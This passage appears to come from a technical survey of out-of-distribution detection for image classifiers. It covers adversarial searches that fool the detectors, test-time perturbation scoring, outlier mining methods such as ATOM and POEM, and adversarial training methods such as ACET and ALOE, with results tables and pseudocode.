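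Borji then tested three detectors, each set to flag 5% of ordinary familiar images. The confidence and energy detectors flagged none of the altered images, fewer than they flag among unaltered ones, because the search had pushed the images further into the accepted range. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. When Borji added the Mahalanobis score to the search, that detector failed too, and the attack succeeded as often as before.

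Amit and colleagues also start from familiar images, but they move them away from the familiar data until the detector's score drops below a threshold, usually within one to four steps. This produces artificial outliers that the model already scores with low confidence, rather than unfamiliar inputs that it scores with high confidence.

### Searching among transformed and generated images

Searching within a pixel budget covers only a tiny part of the space of unfamiliar pictures. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) instead searches over changes that might occur naturally. One search rotates, shifts, resizes and shears an OOD picture, and another changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates an image from a list of numbers called a latent code. This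 search changes the code, here 64 numbers, rather than the pixels.

These choices also keep the results unfamiliar, because a rotated or recoloured house number is still a house number. Yoon and colleagues trained the generator only on OOD images, so it should produce new house numbers or faces, not trucks.

The search works without gradients. At each step, it makes a small random change to the current setting and computes the detector's score for the resulting picture. If the picture scores as more familiar, the search accepts the change. If it scores as less familiar by an amount Δ, the search accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ), which lets it leave a local optimum. Scores are scaled so that Δ = 1 is one standard deviation among familiar images, so a change that lowers familiarity by that much has a 37% chance of acceptance. After 2,000 steps, the search returns the picture that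 scored as most familiar.

The table shows the AUROC of some of their detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from SVHN as the OOD data. The pixel search had a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also could use only the scores, which makes it weaker than PGD.

| Detector | No search | Pixel budget | Rotation, shift, size, shear | Colour | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
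| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

Without a search, the five detectors look almost equally good. ATOM, whose training includes perturbed outliers, hardly suffered from the pixel search but fell to 0.616 against the generator. CSI did much better against the generator than against the pixel search, probably because it learns its features without class labels from images altered in ways much like the rotations and colour changes in this test. Even so, the highest-scoring house number that the generator search found for CSI scored as more familiar than about 3,100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept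 it.

The searches also found specific blind spots. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pictures tinted pink or cyan. ACET tended to accept generated faces with a certain expression, and a detector called SSD repeatedly accepted photographs of blond white women. Classifiers of similar design tended to share their blind spots, but outlier exposure and CSI each caught the pictures that had fooled the other.

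Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, searched the latent codes of StyleGAN generators trained on human faces and cartoon faces. They chose a class, such as "airplane", and used gradient descent to find a face that the model would assign to it. This always succeeded against CIFAR-10 classifiers with no detector, but any face given the chosen label counted as a success, even if the model's confidence was low. In the tests with detectors, the face also had to pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On a WideResNet, human faces met both conditions in 44% of attempts against outlier exposure and 86% against ATOM.

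These rates depend heavily on how well the search works. Against outlier exposure, the search for cartoon faces succeeded in 13% of attempts with gradients and 63% without them, even though gradients give the search strictly more information. For human faces against ATOM, changing the loss function moved the success rate between 16% and 93%. A low rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a good detector. Each rate also comes from only 100 attempts. The procedure sets no limit on how far the latent code may move, so the final picture may not be a normal face. Yoon and colleagues avoided this by keeping their codes on a sphere of fixed size.

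### Perturbing test inputs to detect outliers

Defenders can use the same gradient step at test time. In ODIN, the method of Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the detector alters every incoming picture before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign ∇ log p_m(x).

ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature, such as 1,000, and then applies FGSM to raise the confidence of familiar inputs more than that of unfamiliar ones. For a small step of size ε, the logarithm of the confidence rises by about ε · Σ|gᵢ|, where g is its gradient with respect to the input, so the inputs with the largest gradients gain the most. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than most OOD images, even at the same starting confidence. With a DenseNet classifier and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as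 OOD data, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

The step has to be small. Liang and colleagues tried values up to 0.004, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image, and larger values could make detection worse. They chose the step size and temperature separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from it. In practice, nobody has such images in advance. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the procedure so that it needs no OOD data.

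Later results were less favourable. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ODIN on six OOD sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, its average FPR95 was 63.8%, worse than the 37.2% for plain confidence. In their explanation, confidence on familiar inputs is already near its maximum and has little room to rise, while confidence on similar-looking OOD inputs has plenty. Suppose that, without temperature scaling, a familiar input has a two-class logit gap of 7 and an OOD input has a gap of 1. Adding 1 to both gaps raises the familiar confidence from 0.9991 to 0.9997 and the OOD confidence from 0.73 to 0.88, so the two inputs are harder to separate.

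Their own method, PRO, instead takes several gradient steps that lower the confidence and uses the lowest value it finds. Subtracting 1 from both gaps leaves the familiar input's confidence at 0.998 but lowers the OOD input's to 0.50. On the same six sets, PRO reduced the average FPR95 of plain confidence from 37.2% to 31.4%, although AUROC barely changed (0.898 to 0.901).

*AdvProb* (2025), an anonymous NeurIPS submission, combines six such steps, each a separate FGSM step from the same picture. Five of them change a class probability, by raising the top class, raising or lowering the second class, and raising or lowering the least likely class. The sixth moves the features towards the average for the predicted class. AdvProb records how the model's output changes, including whether the label flips after two of the steps, and passes the results to a classifier made of decision trees. For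 a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 0.924 with plain confidence to 0.970, and FPR95 fell from 22.3% to 13.9%. The comparison is uneven because the decision trees were trained on a sixth OOD set, while plain confidence needs no OOD data.

The manuscript's measurements only partly support its hypothesis that familiar inputs are more stable under small changes. OOD inputs changed label more often, and their features moved further. But the first three steps changed the confidence of familiar inputs more than that of OOD inputs, as Liang and colleagues' explanation of ODIN would predict. Which group looks more stable therefore depends on the direction of the step and on what is measured. *AdaSCALE* (2025) also found that under a small change to the image, the positions of the strongest activations inside the network shift more for OOD inputs.

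It is unclear how much a model's response to small input changes adds to the information in its original output. Kalita and Singh (2026) studied this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, using mild image changes such as small rotations and blurring, mainly to spot misclassified familiar images. On ordinary data, a score based on the stability of the prediction did worse than the model's original confidence in every family of models, and it required several extra passes through the network. They also proved that a label can flip only if the logits change by a large amount compared with the gap between the top two, which the original output already contains.

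The stability score was much more useful when an attack had manipulated the model's confidence. For images altered by PGD with a budget of 2/255, it separated attacked from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Attackers could evade the check by also optimising for stability, but their attacks then succeeded much less often.

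## Which outliers teach the detector most

Outlier exposure picks its training outliers at random, and most of them soon become easy for the model to reject. Outliers that the model scores with high confidence are rarer and harder, and up to a point they are more useful in training.

High-confidence outliers are hard to reject because their scores fall among those of familiar inputs. In the earlier made-up AUROC example, any threshold that rejects the outlier scored 0.98 also rejects four of the five familiar inputs. Separating the outlier from those four requires changing the model.

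### How strongly each outlier changes the model

The outlier-exposure penalty for one outlier is −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ. Since log pₖ equals zₖ − log Σⱼ exp zⱼ, the penalty can be written as

log Σⱼ exp zⱼ − (1/K) · Σₖ zₖ,

and its derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/K. Training therefore lowers the logit of every class with a probability above 1/K and raises the others.

If a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier a confidence of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes, the derivative is 0.89 for the top class and about −0.099 for each of the others, so the gradient has a length of √(0.89² + 9 · 0.099²), or about 0.94. If the confidence is 0.15 and the remainder is again spread evenly, the derivatives are 0.05 and about −0.006, and the length is about 0.053. The confident outlier's gradient is about 18 times as long. The change in the network's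 weights also depends on how those weights affect the logits, so 18 is only a rough guide to how much more the confident outlier changes them.

Other training losses also have small gradients on outliers the model already detects. If the model has an extra output for "unknown", the derivative of the loss with respect to that output's logit is the output's probability minus 1, which is close to zero when the model gives "unknown" a high probability. The energy loss of Liu and colleagues has a gradient of exactly zero for any outlier whose energy is already above the margin.

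Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with an extra "unknown" output, using randomly chosen outliers, to see how common easy outliers are. Every ten epochs, they scored 400,000 images from the outlier collection. The model soon gave most of them a probability of "unknown" close to 1, and the share grew as training went on. Most of the outliers used later in training therefore hardly changed the model.

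### How ATOM selects and perturbs outliers

Their method, ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining), combines a search for hard outliers with attacks on them. It minimises

(average over familiar inputs of −log p_y(x)) + λ · (average over selected outliers of max −log p_{K+1}(x′)),

where p_{K+1} is the probability of "unknown", the maximum is over all images x′ within the perturbation budget of the outlier, and λ is 1. Each epoch has four steps:

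1. Draw 400,000 random images from the outlier collection and compute the current model's probability of "unknown" for each.
2. Sort them from the lowest probability (the hardest outliers) to the highest.
3. Skip the hardest fraction q and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on the familiar data and these outliers. In each batch, use PGD to perturb half of the outliers so that their probability of "unknown" falls, and leave the other half unchanged.

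With q = 0.125, ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest images, keeps the next 100,000 and discards the 250,000 easiest. In the next epoch, ATOM repeats the selection with the updated model and a new sample from about 79 million web images. PGD takes five steps of 2/255 from a random starting point and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues chose q with a validation set of 10,000 other pictures from the same web collection, so they needed no images from the OOD test sets. The chosen q was 0.125 for CIFAR-10, 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and 0 for SVHN. Training took about 21 hours, compared with 5 for outlier exposure.

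### A Gaussian model of outlier mining

Chen and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that mining can help. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean μ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The detector accepts every input within a distance r of a centre u. When d is large, nearly all familiar inputs lie about σ√d from μ, so a good detector has u near μ and r about σ√d + σγ, where γ sets the margin.

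OOD inputs can follow any distribution that puts at most a small probability δ within distance σ√d + σγ + ε√d of μ. The last term, ε√d, is the farthest an attacker can move an input by changing each of its d numbers by up to ε.

The hard part is finding μ to within roughly σγ. The average of n familiar inputs misses μ by about σ√(d/n), so averaging alone takes about d/γ² of them. Outliers can reduce that number if they surround the familiar data. If they lie on a sphere around μ, they are all equally far from μ, but any wrong centre is closer to some of them than μ is. The method starts from the average of a few familiar inputs and searches nearby for the centre with the fewest outliers inside a set distance, counting any that an attack could push inside.

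Real collections of outliers are mixed. In the model, only a small share ν of the collection lies on the sphere, an equal share is familiar inputs included by mistake, and the rest is scattered far away. The distant outliers are far from every plausible centre, so they don't help to identify the true one. The familiar inputs lie close to the true centre, so they count as evidence against it. Mining removes most of both groups by keeping only outliers whose distance from the estimated centre is within a certain interval.

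With mining, about d/γ⁴ familiar inputs are enough. With high probability, the resulting detector rejects at most a share exp(−cγ²) of familiar inputs, for some constant c, and accepts at most a share δ of OOD inputs under attack. Chen and colleagues give the example γ = d^(1/8). For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and γ is about 2.7, so mining reduces the number of familiar inputs needed from roughly 413 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

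But the theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of the experiments. The number of outliers needed grows as exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²), where C is a large constant and η measures how evenly the useful outliers cover the sphere. In the example, this is more than 10²⁴ even if C is only 1. If the useful outliers cover the sphere perfectly evenly, a simpler method needs only about d/(ν²γ²), or roughly 41,000 when ν is 0.1. The theorem also requires ε to be no more than about σγ²/d, which is σ/413 here. With a perturbation budget ε of 8/255, the standard deviation σ would have to be at least 13, although pixel values range from 0 to 1. The proof shows how easy outliers and hidden familiar inputs can mislead training, but it gives no guarantee for ATOM.

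### What mining and perturbation each contribute

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM with each component removed. The table shows FPR95, averaged over six OOD test sets, for ordinary OOD images and for the same images after a 40-step attack on the detector with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
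| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Perturbation, no mining | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Mining, no perturbation | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100% |
| ATOM (both) | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Mining alone gave no protection against the attack, but it made perturbation more effective. On CIFAR-100, it also accounted for most of the improvement on ordinary images.

Mining also helped when the attacker could only corrupt each OOD image with effects such as blur and bad weather, then choose the most familiar-looking of 75 versions. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 56% for outlier exposure, 42% for perturbation alone, 31% for mining alone and 25% for ATOM. None of these methods had trained on corrupted images.

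At the time, ATOM scored far better under attack than earlier methods. Its attacked FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 20.6%, compared with 74.5% for ACET, which was trained on the same web pictures. But ATOM's figure rose to 26.9% when Chen and colleagues used 100 steps and five restarts, and other researchers later measured much lower robustness scores for it. Each result also comes from a single training run.

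### When an outlier is too hard

Some of the hardest images in the web collection are leftover photographs of cats and trucks, so mining by score would tend to select them. If 1% of the 400,000 candidates show a familiar class and all of them are among the hardest, they make up 4% of the 100,000 images that ATOM would select with q = 0. ATOM skips the hardest images to avoid selecting these photographs. The table shows how q affected FPR95 on ordinary OOD images.

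| Skipped fraction q | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 38.6% |
| SVHN | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

For SVHN, training on the hardest outliers worked best, since few web photographs resemble its cropped house numbers. For CIFAR-100, skipping the hardest eighth cut FPR95 by more than 17 points. However, q = 0.5 scored best on the validation set, and using it made FPR95 about five points worse on these test sets, so the right amount to skip is hard to find in advance.

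Chen and colleagues then replaced the web pictures with random crops of ImageNet photographs, which are less likely to show a whole familiar object. Skipping nothing now worked best for all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's FPR95 fell from 32.3% to 15.5%, but plain outlier exposure's fell even more, from 49.2% to 18.5%, so the choice of collection mattered more than mining. On CIFAR-10, however, the ImageNet crops raised FPR95 for ordinary images from 1.7% to 4.1% for ATOM and from 3.7% to 9.7% for outlier exposure, so no collection was best for everything.

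The gradient calculation shows why familiar images hidden in the outlier collection are harmful. A cat classified with a confidence of 0.99 has a gradient of length 0.94, equal to that of a mailbox with the same probabilities, so training pushes the model to be unsure about cats. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, compared 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 outliers and found that the CIFAR-10 images tended to have the larger outlier-exposure penalty.

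They measured the damage by mixing CIFAR-10 images into the outliers. Averaged over their six OOD test sets, the FPR95 of outlier exposure was 6.6% when half of the outliers were CIFAR-10 images, 16.8% when 90% were, and 28.1% when 95% were. Random selection evidently tolerates a lot of contamination, perhaps because the classification loss still rewards confidence on correctly labelled images of the same classes. These tests didn't involve mining, which would raise the proportion of CIFAR-10 images further.

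To limit the damage, Fukuda and Aizawa replace −log p in the penalty with the first few terms of its Taylor series around p = 1, which begins (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2. Unlike −log p, this sum stays finite as p approaches zero. Here are the gradient lengths for ten classes, with two terms of the series:

| Confidence | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Two Taylor terms | 0.0007 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

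The weight λ can make up for the gradients' smaller overall size, so the important change is how their size varies with confidence. Moderately confident outliers now have the largest gradients, and those at 0.99 confidence have almost no effect. With 95% contamination, this loss cut average FPR95 from 28.1% to 11.4%. But it shrinks the gradient of a genuine outlier at 0.99 just as much, including one whose confidence was raised to that level by an attack. Fukuda and Aizawa report, however, that the loss also works with methods that resample or synthesise outliers.

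Another approach is to remove the familiar images before training. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two earlier methods, UDG and ETOOD, that use clustering to identify the familiar images in an unlabelled collection.

### POEM: choosing outliers near the boundary

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) selects outliers that the model classifies least confidently, rather than those it scores as most familiar. It estimates f(x), the logit of the probability that x is an outlier, and ranks images by the boundary score −|f(x)|, which is highest when the probability is one half. An image with f = 0.2 (a probability of 0.55) ranks above both an obvious outlier at f = 3 (0.95) and an image at f = −3 (0.05) that the model scores as clearly familiar. Mining with q = 0 would choose the image at f = −3 first. POEM's ranking should therefore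 pass over many hidden familiar images without a setting like q.

The estimate is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) are the network's features and w is a list of weights. POEM fits w by Bayesian linear regression, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for familiar inputs, which gives a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. In each epoch, it draws one w from that distribution, uses it to score 400,000 candidates, and trains on the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores, using the energy loss. It then updates the distribution with features from the last four epochs.

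The random draw of w, a technique called Thompson sampling, is meant to keep the selection from always depending on the current best estimate of the boundary. If that estimate is wrong, a method that always uses it may never select the outliers that would correct it. Different draws put the boundary in different places, especially where there is little data to fix its position.

Ming and colleagues compared POEM with random selection and with ATOM's mining without its perturbation. All the methods used ImageNet crops as outliers, and they averaged FPR95 over six OOD test sets.

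| Selection and loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, outlier exposure | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Random, energy | 4.6% | 19.3% |
| Hardest first, extra output | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| POEM, extra output | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| POEM, energy | 2.5% | 15.1% |

POEM's selection beat hardest-first mining on both datasets when both methods used the extra-output loss. It also beat random selection when both used the energy loss, by about two points on one dataset and four on the other. Tripling the number of random outliers for CIFAR-100 reduced FPR95 by only 0.06 points, so the number of outliers alone doesn't explain POEM's advantage. Training with POEM took 10.3 hours, compared with 5.0 for random selection with the energy loss.

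Ming and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two Gaussian clusters, with familiar inputs around μ and outliers around −μ. The detector is a linear classifier that uses the difference between the average familiar input and the average selected outlier. They prove that an upper bound on its error falls as the selected outliers get closer to the boundary. The theorem supports the method less than it seems to, because it doesn't compare the method with random selection, which would do better in this model. Randomly chosen outliers average about −μ, so the difference between the averages is about 2μ. Outliers very close to the boundary average about zero in the direction of μ, so the difference is only about μ, with just as much noise in the other directions.

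### DivOE: moving outliers towards the boundary

Selection fails if the collection contains no outliers near the boundary. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, which makes new ones by attacking the outliers it has. In each batch, DivOE leaves half of the outliers unchanged and perturbs the other half with five steps of PGD to increase their outlier-exposure penalty, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The outlier part of the loss is the sum of the two halves' average penalties.

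Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with DivOE for ten epochs. Average FPR95 over five ordinary OOD sets fell from 13.8% with outlier exposure to 11.7% with DivOE on CIFAR-10, and from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100. Almost all the CIFAR-10 gain came from one test set of textures, where FPR95 fell from 21.8% to 12.3%. On cropped pictures of scenes, FPR95 rose from 1.0% to 3.0%.

Perturbing every outlier was worse than perturbing none. FPR95 rose to 22.1% on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% on CIFAR-100. Further tests on CIFAR-100 varied both the share of outliers perturbed and the budget:

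| Budget (scale 0 to 1) | 10% perturbed | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.6% | 26.2% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 23.5% | 24.2% | 24.8% | 43.2% |
| 0.125 | 24.8% | 25.4% | 24.9% | 49.7% |

A small number of hard outliers was enough to get the full benefit, and perturbing one in ten outliers worked best at every budget. When every outlier was perturbed, the detector got much worse at rejecting some ordinary OOD images, including the cropped scenes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training set needs harder examples but must also keep its original variety.

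The direction of the perturbation also mattered, but other directions helped too. On CIFAR-100, replacing the attack with random noise lowered FPR95 from 27.7% to 26.2%, about half of DivOE's improvement. On CIFAR-10, noise gave about a quarter of DivOE's improvement. Even a reversed attack, which made the outliers easier to detect, helped very slightly on both datasets.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, mining made almost no difference when the loss was held constant. With the energy loss, hardest-first mining and POEM both had an FPR95 of 17.8%, compared with 18.2% for random outliers. Outlier exposure, which uses random outliers with a different loss, had 13.8%. Ming and colleagues had measured a clear gain for POEM, which may be because they trained from scratch for 100 epochs with a much larger outlier collection. DivOE can be combined with mined or random outliers, and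 adding it to POEM lowered FPR95 from 17.8% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Variety as well as difficulty

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to want varied outliers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Many detectors may separate the familiar data perfectly from a narrow set of outliers, and some of them will fail badly on other OOD inputs. Each new kind of outlier rules out some of those detectors. Yao and colleagues prove that adding outliers cannot raise the worst error among the remaining detectors, so it cannot raise the upper bound they derive for test error either. Because the proof compares a set of outliers with a larger set that contains it, it doesn't settle whether a fixed number of training images should be varied or hard.

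Their method, diverseMix, makes a new outlier by blending two existing ones, x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and adjusts λ to the images involved. The theory assumes that a sufficiently even blend of two classes, such as a mailbox and a teapot, belongs to neither. An older method, MixOE, blends an outlier with a familiar image instead. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as training the model to make near-uniform predictions on the blends and confident ones on the familiar data. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MixOE was about level with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 but much worse on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was 35.3%, compared with 27.7% for outlier exposure. They point out that MixOE was designed to tell apart closely related classes.

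Recent work also selects outliers that cause a range of errors. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) deals with training data in which some classes have many images and others very few. It sorts candidate outliers by the total probability the model gives to the rare classes, then selects equal numbers that resemble rare classes, common classes or neither. Ranking by confidence alone could fill the training set with outliers that resemble the same few classes.

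Outliers close to the familiar data don't guarantee good results either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers, so both came from the same source. Outlier exposure still had an FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 0.858 on other datasets. A new method, RecOE, lowered FPR95 to 63.6%, but AUROC fell to 0.808.

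Li and colleagues found a similar limit at the other extreme, with OOD inputs that look nothing like the outliers. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with natural photographs as outliers, detection improved on most of their test sets of unfamiliar classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

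## Training the detector on perturbed outliers

ATOM and DivOE are both forms of min-max training that perturb some of their outliers. An inner search changes each of those outliers to raise the model's loss on it, and an outer step then changes the model to lower that loss. The aim is for the model to have low confidence on every picture within the perturbation budget of an outlier, not only on the outlier itself.

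### One training step

The training process minimises

(average over familiar inputs of −log p_y(x)) + λ · (average over outliers of max L(u′)),

where L is the outlier loss, such as the outlier-exposure penalty, and the maximum is over all valid images u′ within ε of the outlier u. With ε = 0, this is ordinary outlier exposure. One step looks like this:

```
x, y = next batch of familiar images and their labels
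u    = next batch of outliers
v    = u
best = u
repeat 40 times:
    v    = project(v + η · sign(gradient of L(v) with respect to v))
    best = for each image, whichever of best and v has the larger L
loss    = mean(−log p_y(x)) + λ · mean(L(best))
weights = weights − rate · (gradient of loss with respect to weights)
```

The loop changes the pixels while the weights stay fixed, and the last line then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The search has to start again at every step because the model keeps changing. Nguyen and colleagues instead added a fixed set of fooling images to the training data of their digit network, and a new search soon found more that fooled it.

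The search rarely finds the true maximum, so the loss in the last two lines is an underestimate. If the search is weak, the loss can be low even when high-confidence images remain close to the outliers, and the training curve will not show them.

The search also takes most of the computing time. Suppose that a forward pass over one batch, computing gradients back to the pixels, and computing gradients for the weights each take one unit of time. Without the search, a training step on two equal batches takes about 6 units. A 40-step search on one batch needs no gradients for the weights, so it adds 40 × 2 = 80 units. The whole step then takes about 14 times as long, which turns a one-day training run into a two-week one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, thought that training ACET and ATOM on images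 of ImageNet size would take too much computation.

### CEDA and ACET

ACET, which Hein and colleagues presented in 2019, is an early example of this training. It uses the blurred noise images and the search described earlier (40 steps with a budget of 0.3), and each batch contains equal numbers of familiar and noise images. For comparison, Hein and colleagues trained a model on the same noise without the search, a method they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

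The table shows the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 models, with AUROC in brackets. The attack on the noise used the same budget as in training but ran for 200 steps.

| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 (0.827) | 0.100 (1.000) | 0.100 (1.000) |
| Noise after the attack | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.985 (0.032) | 0.112 (0.999) |
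| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 (0.850) | 0.327 (0.978) | 0.263 (0.981) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 (0.856) | 0.761 (0.850) | 0.764 (0.852) |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.100. CEDA reached it on ordinary noise, but its confidence rose to 0.985 when the noise was attacked, so training on noise alone gave almost no protection. The search was needed here, but not on handwritten digits, where CEDA's mean confidence on attacked noise was 0.102, slightly better than ACET's 0.162.

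On real photographs, the search added little. AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981, but CEDA had already reached 0.978. Against CIFAR-100, neither method improved on the plain model. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images that are structured like the training data. Blurred noise does little to help the model tell a fox from a dog.

Neither CEDA nor ACET reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.1% for both the plain model and CEDA, and 91.6% for ACET. On the other three datasets, ACET's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the plain model's.

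ACET also reduced confidence on familiar images that an attack had altered to change their predicted label, although it wasn't trained on such images. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 0.1, mean confidence on these images fell from 1.000 to 0.633. AUROC rose from 0.034 to 0.512, which is about chance.

The attacked noise in these early tests came from the same source as the training outliers, so the tests didn't show whether robustness would carry over to attacks on photographs. Meinke and colleagues later used stronger attacks to test versions of ACET trained on photographs, and found these versions much less robust than earlier work had reported.

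### From noise to photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) retrained ACET with photographs from the web collection as outliers. They also changed the outlier loss. The original ACET minimises the logarithm of the confidence, which they found harder to optimise than the outlier-exposure penalty.

The gradients suggest why. The derivative of log p_m with respect to the top logit is 1 − p_m, which vanishes as the confidence approaches 1. Here are the lengths of the two gradients with respect to the logits, for ten classes with the remaining probability spread evenly:

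| Confidence on the outlier | 0.15 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the confidence | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Outlier-exposure penalty | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The original loss has its largest gradients on outliers the model already handles well, and almost no gradient on those a successful search produces.

Augustin and colleagues also measured the perturbation budget with the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Their budget of 1 for outliers allows a change of about 4.6/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or a much larger change to a few of them. The search follows the gradient instead of its sign, and projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget back to the allowed length.

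Training was still difficult with the new loss. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 repeatedly produced a model that was unsure about everything, with a mean confidence near 0.1 even on the familiar test images.

The objective can favor this outcome. With ten classes, the penalty on an outlier is about 10.3 if the search has raised the model's confidence to 0.9999, and 2.3 if the prediction is uniform. When λ = 1, a model that classifies every familiar image perfectly but is fooled this badly on every outlier therefore has a total loss of 10.3, while a model that gives uniform predictions for every image has a total loss of 4.6. Augustin and colleagues obtained a usable ACET model only with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and a shorter training run.

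They also found that a 20-step search often failed to get near the maximum and that the model gradually became less robust, so they raised the number of steps to 40 over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, no combination of network, search schedule and data augmentation that they tried produced a usable ACET model. Meinke and colleagues had similar trouble with both ACET and ATOM, and some of their runs produced almost no robustness. They point out that this kind of training flattens the confidence around outliers. The gradient can then be exactly zero at the starting point, so a gradient search cannot move.

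Two measurements on held-out data would catch these failures early. Falling confidence on familiar images indicates a collapse. The search used in training is weak if a longer search from several starting points finds much higher confidence.

Training on photographs also lowers accuracy more than training on noise. In Meinke and colleagues' comparison, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0% for the plain model and 93.4% for ACET. On CIFAR-100, it was 77.4% for the plain model, 73.0% for ACET and 68.3% for ATOM. For house numbers, however, Augustin and colleagues found that ACET raised accuracy slightly, from 97.3% to 97.8%. Web photographs look so little like house numbers that the model can reject them without losing much accuracy.

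The choice of photographs also matters. Chen and colleagues' ACET model for CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 74.5% under attack when they trained it on the web collection, and 17.1% when they used ImageNet crops instead.

### Perturbing familiar inputs too

An attacker can also perturb an image of a stop sign so that the detector rejects it. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues developed adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure (ALOE), which perturbs both the familiar images and the outliers during training. The first term of the objective becomes the average, over familiar images, of the largest value of −log p_y(x′) among all images x′ within ε of the original. The second term is the worst-case outlier-exposure penalty, weighted by λ = 0.5.

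ALOE uses a much smaller budget than ACET, 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search starts at a random point and takes two steps of 1/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each batch has 64 familiar images and 128 outliers. By the same estimate as before, the search makes a training step only a little over twice as long.

The table gives the original 2020 results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD test sets. The attack used ten steps and a budget of 1/255 to alter both the familiar and the OOD images.

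| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.1% | 0.916 | 0.103 | 99.98% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.6% | 0.985 | 0.251 | 99.99% |
| Perturbed familiar images, no outliers | 93.0% | 0.872 | 0.667 | 98.4% |
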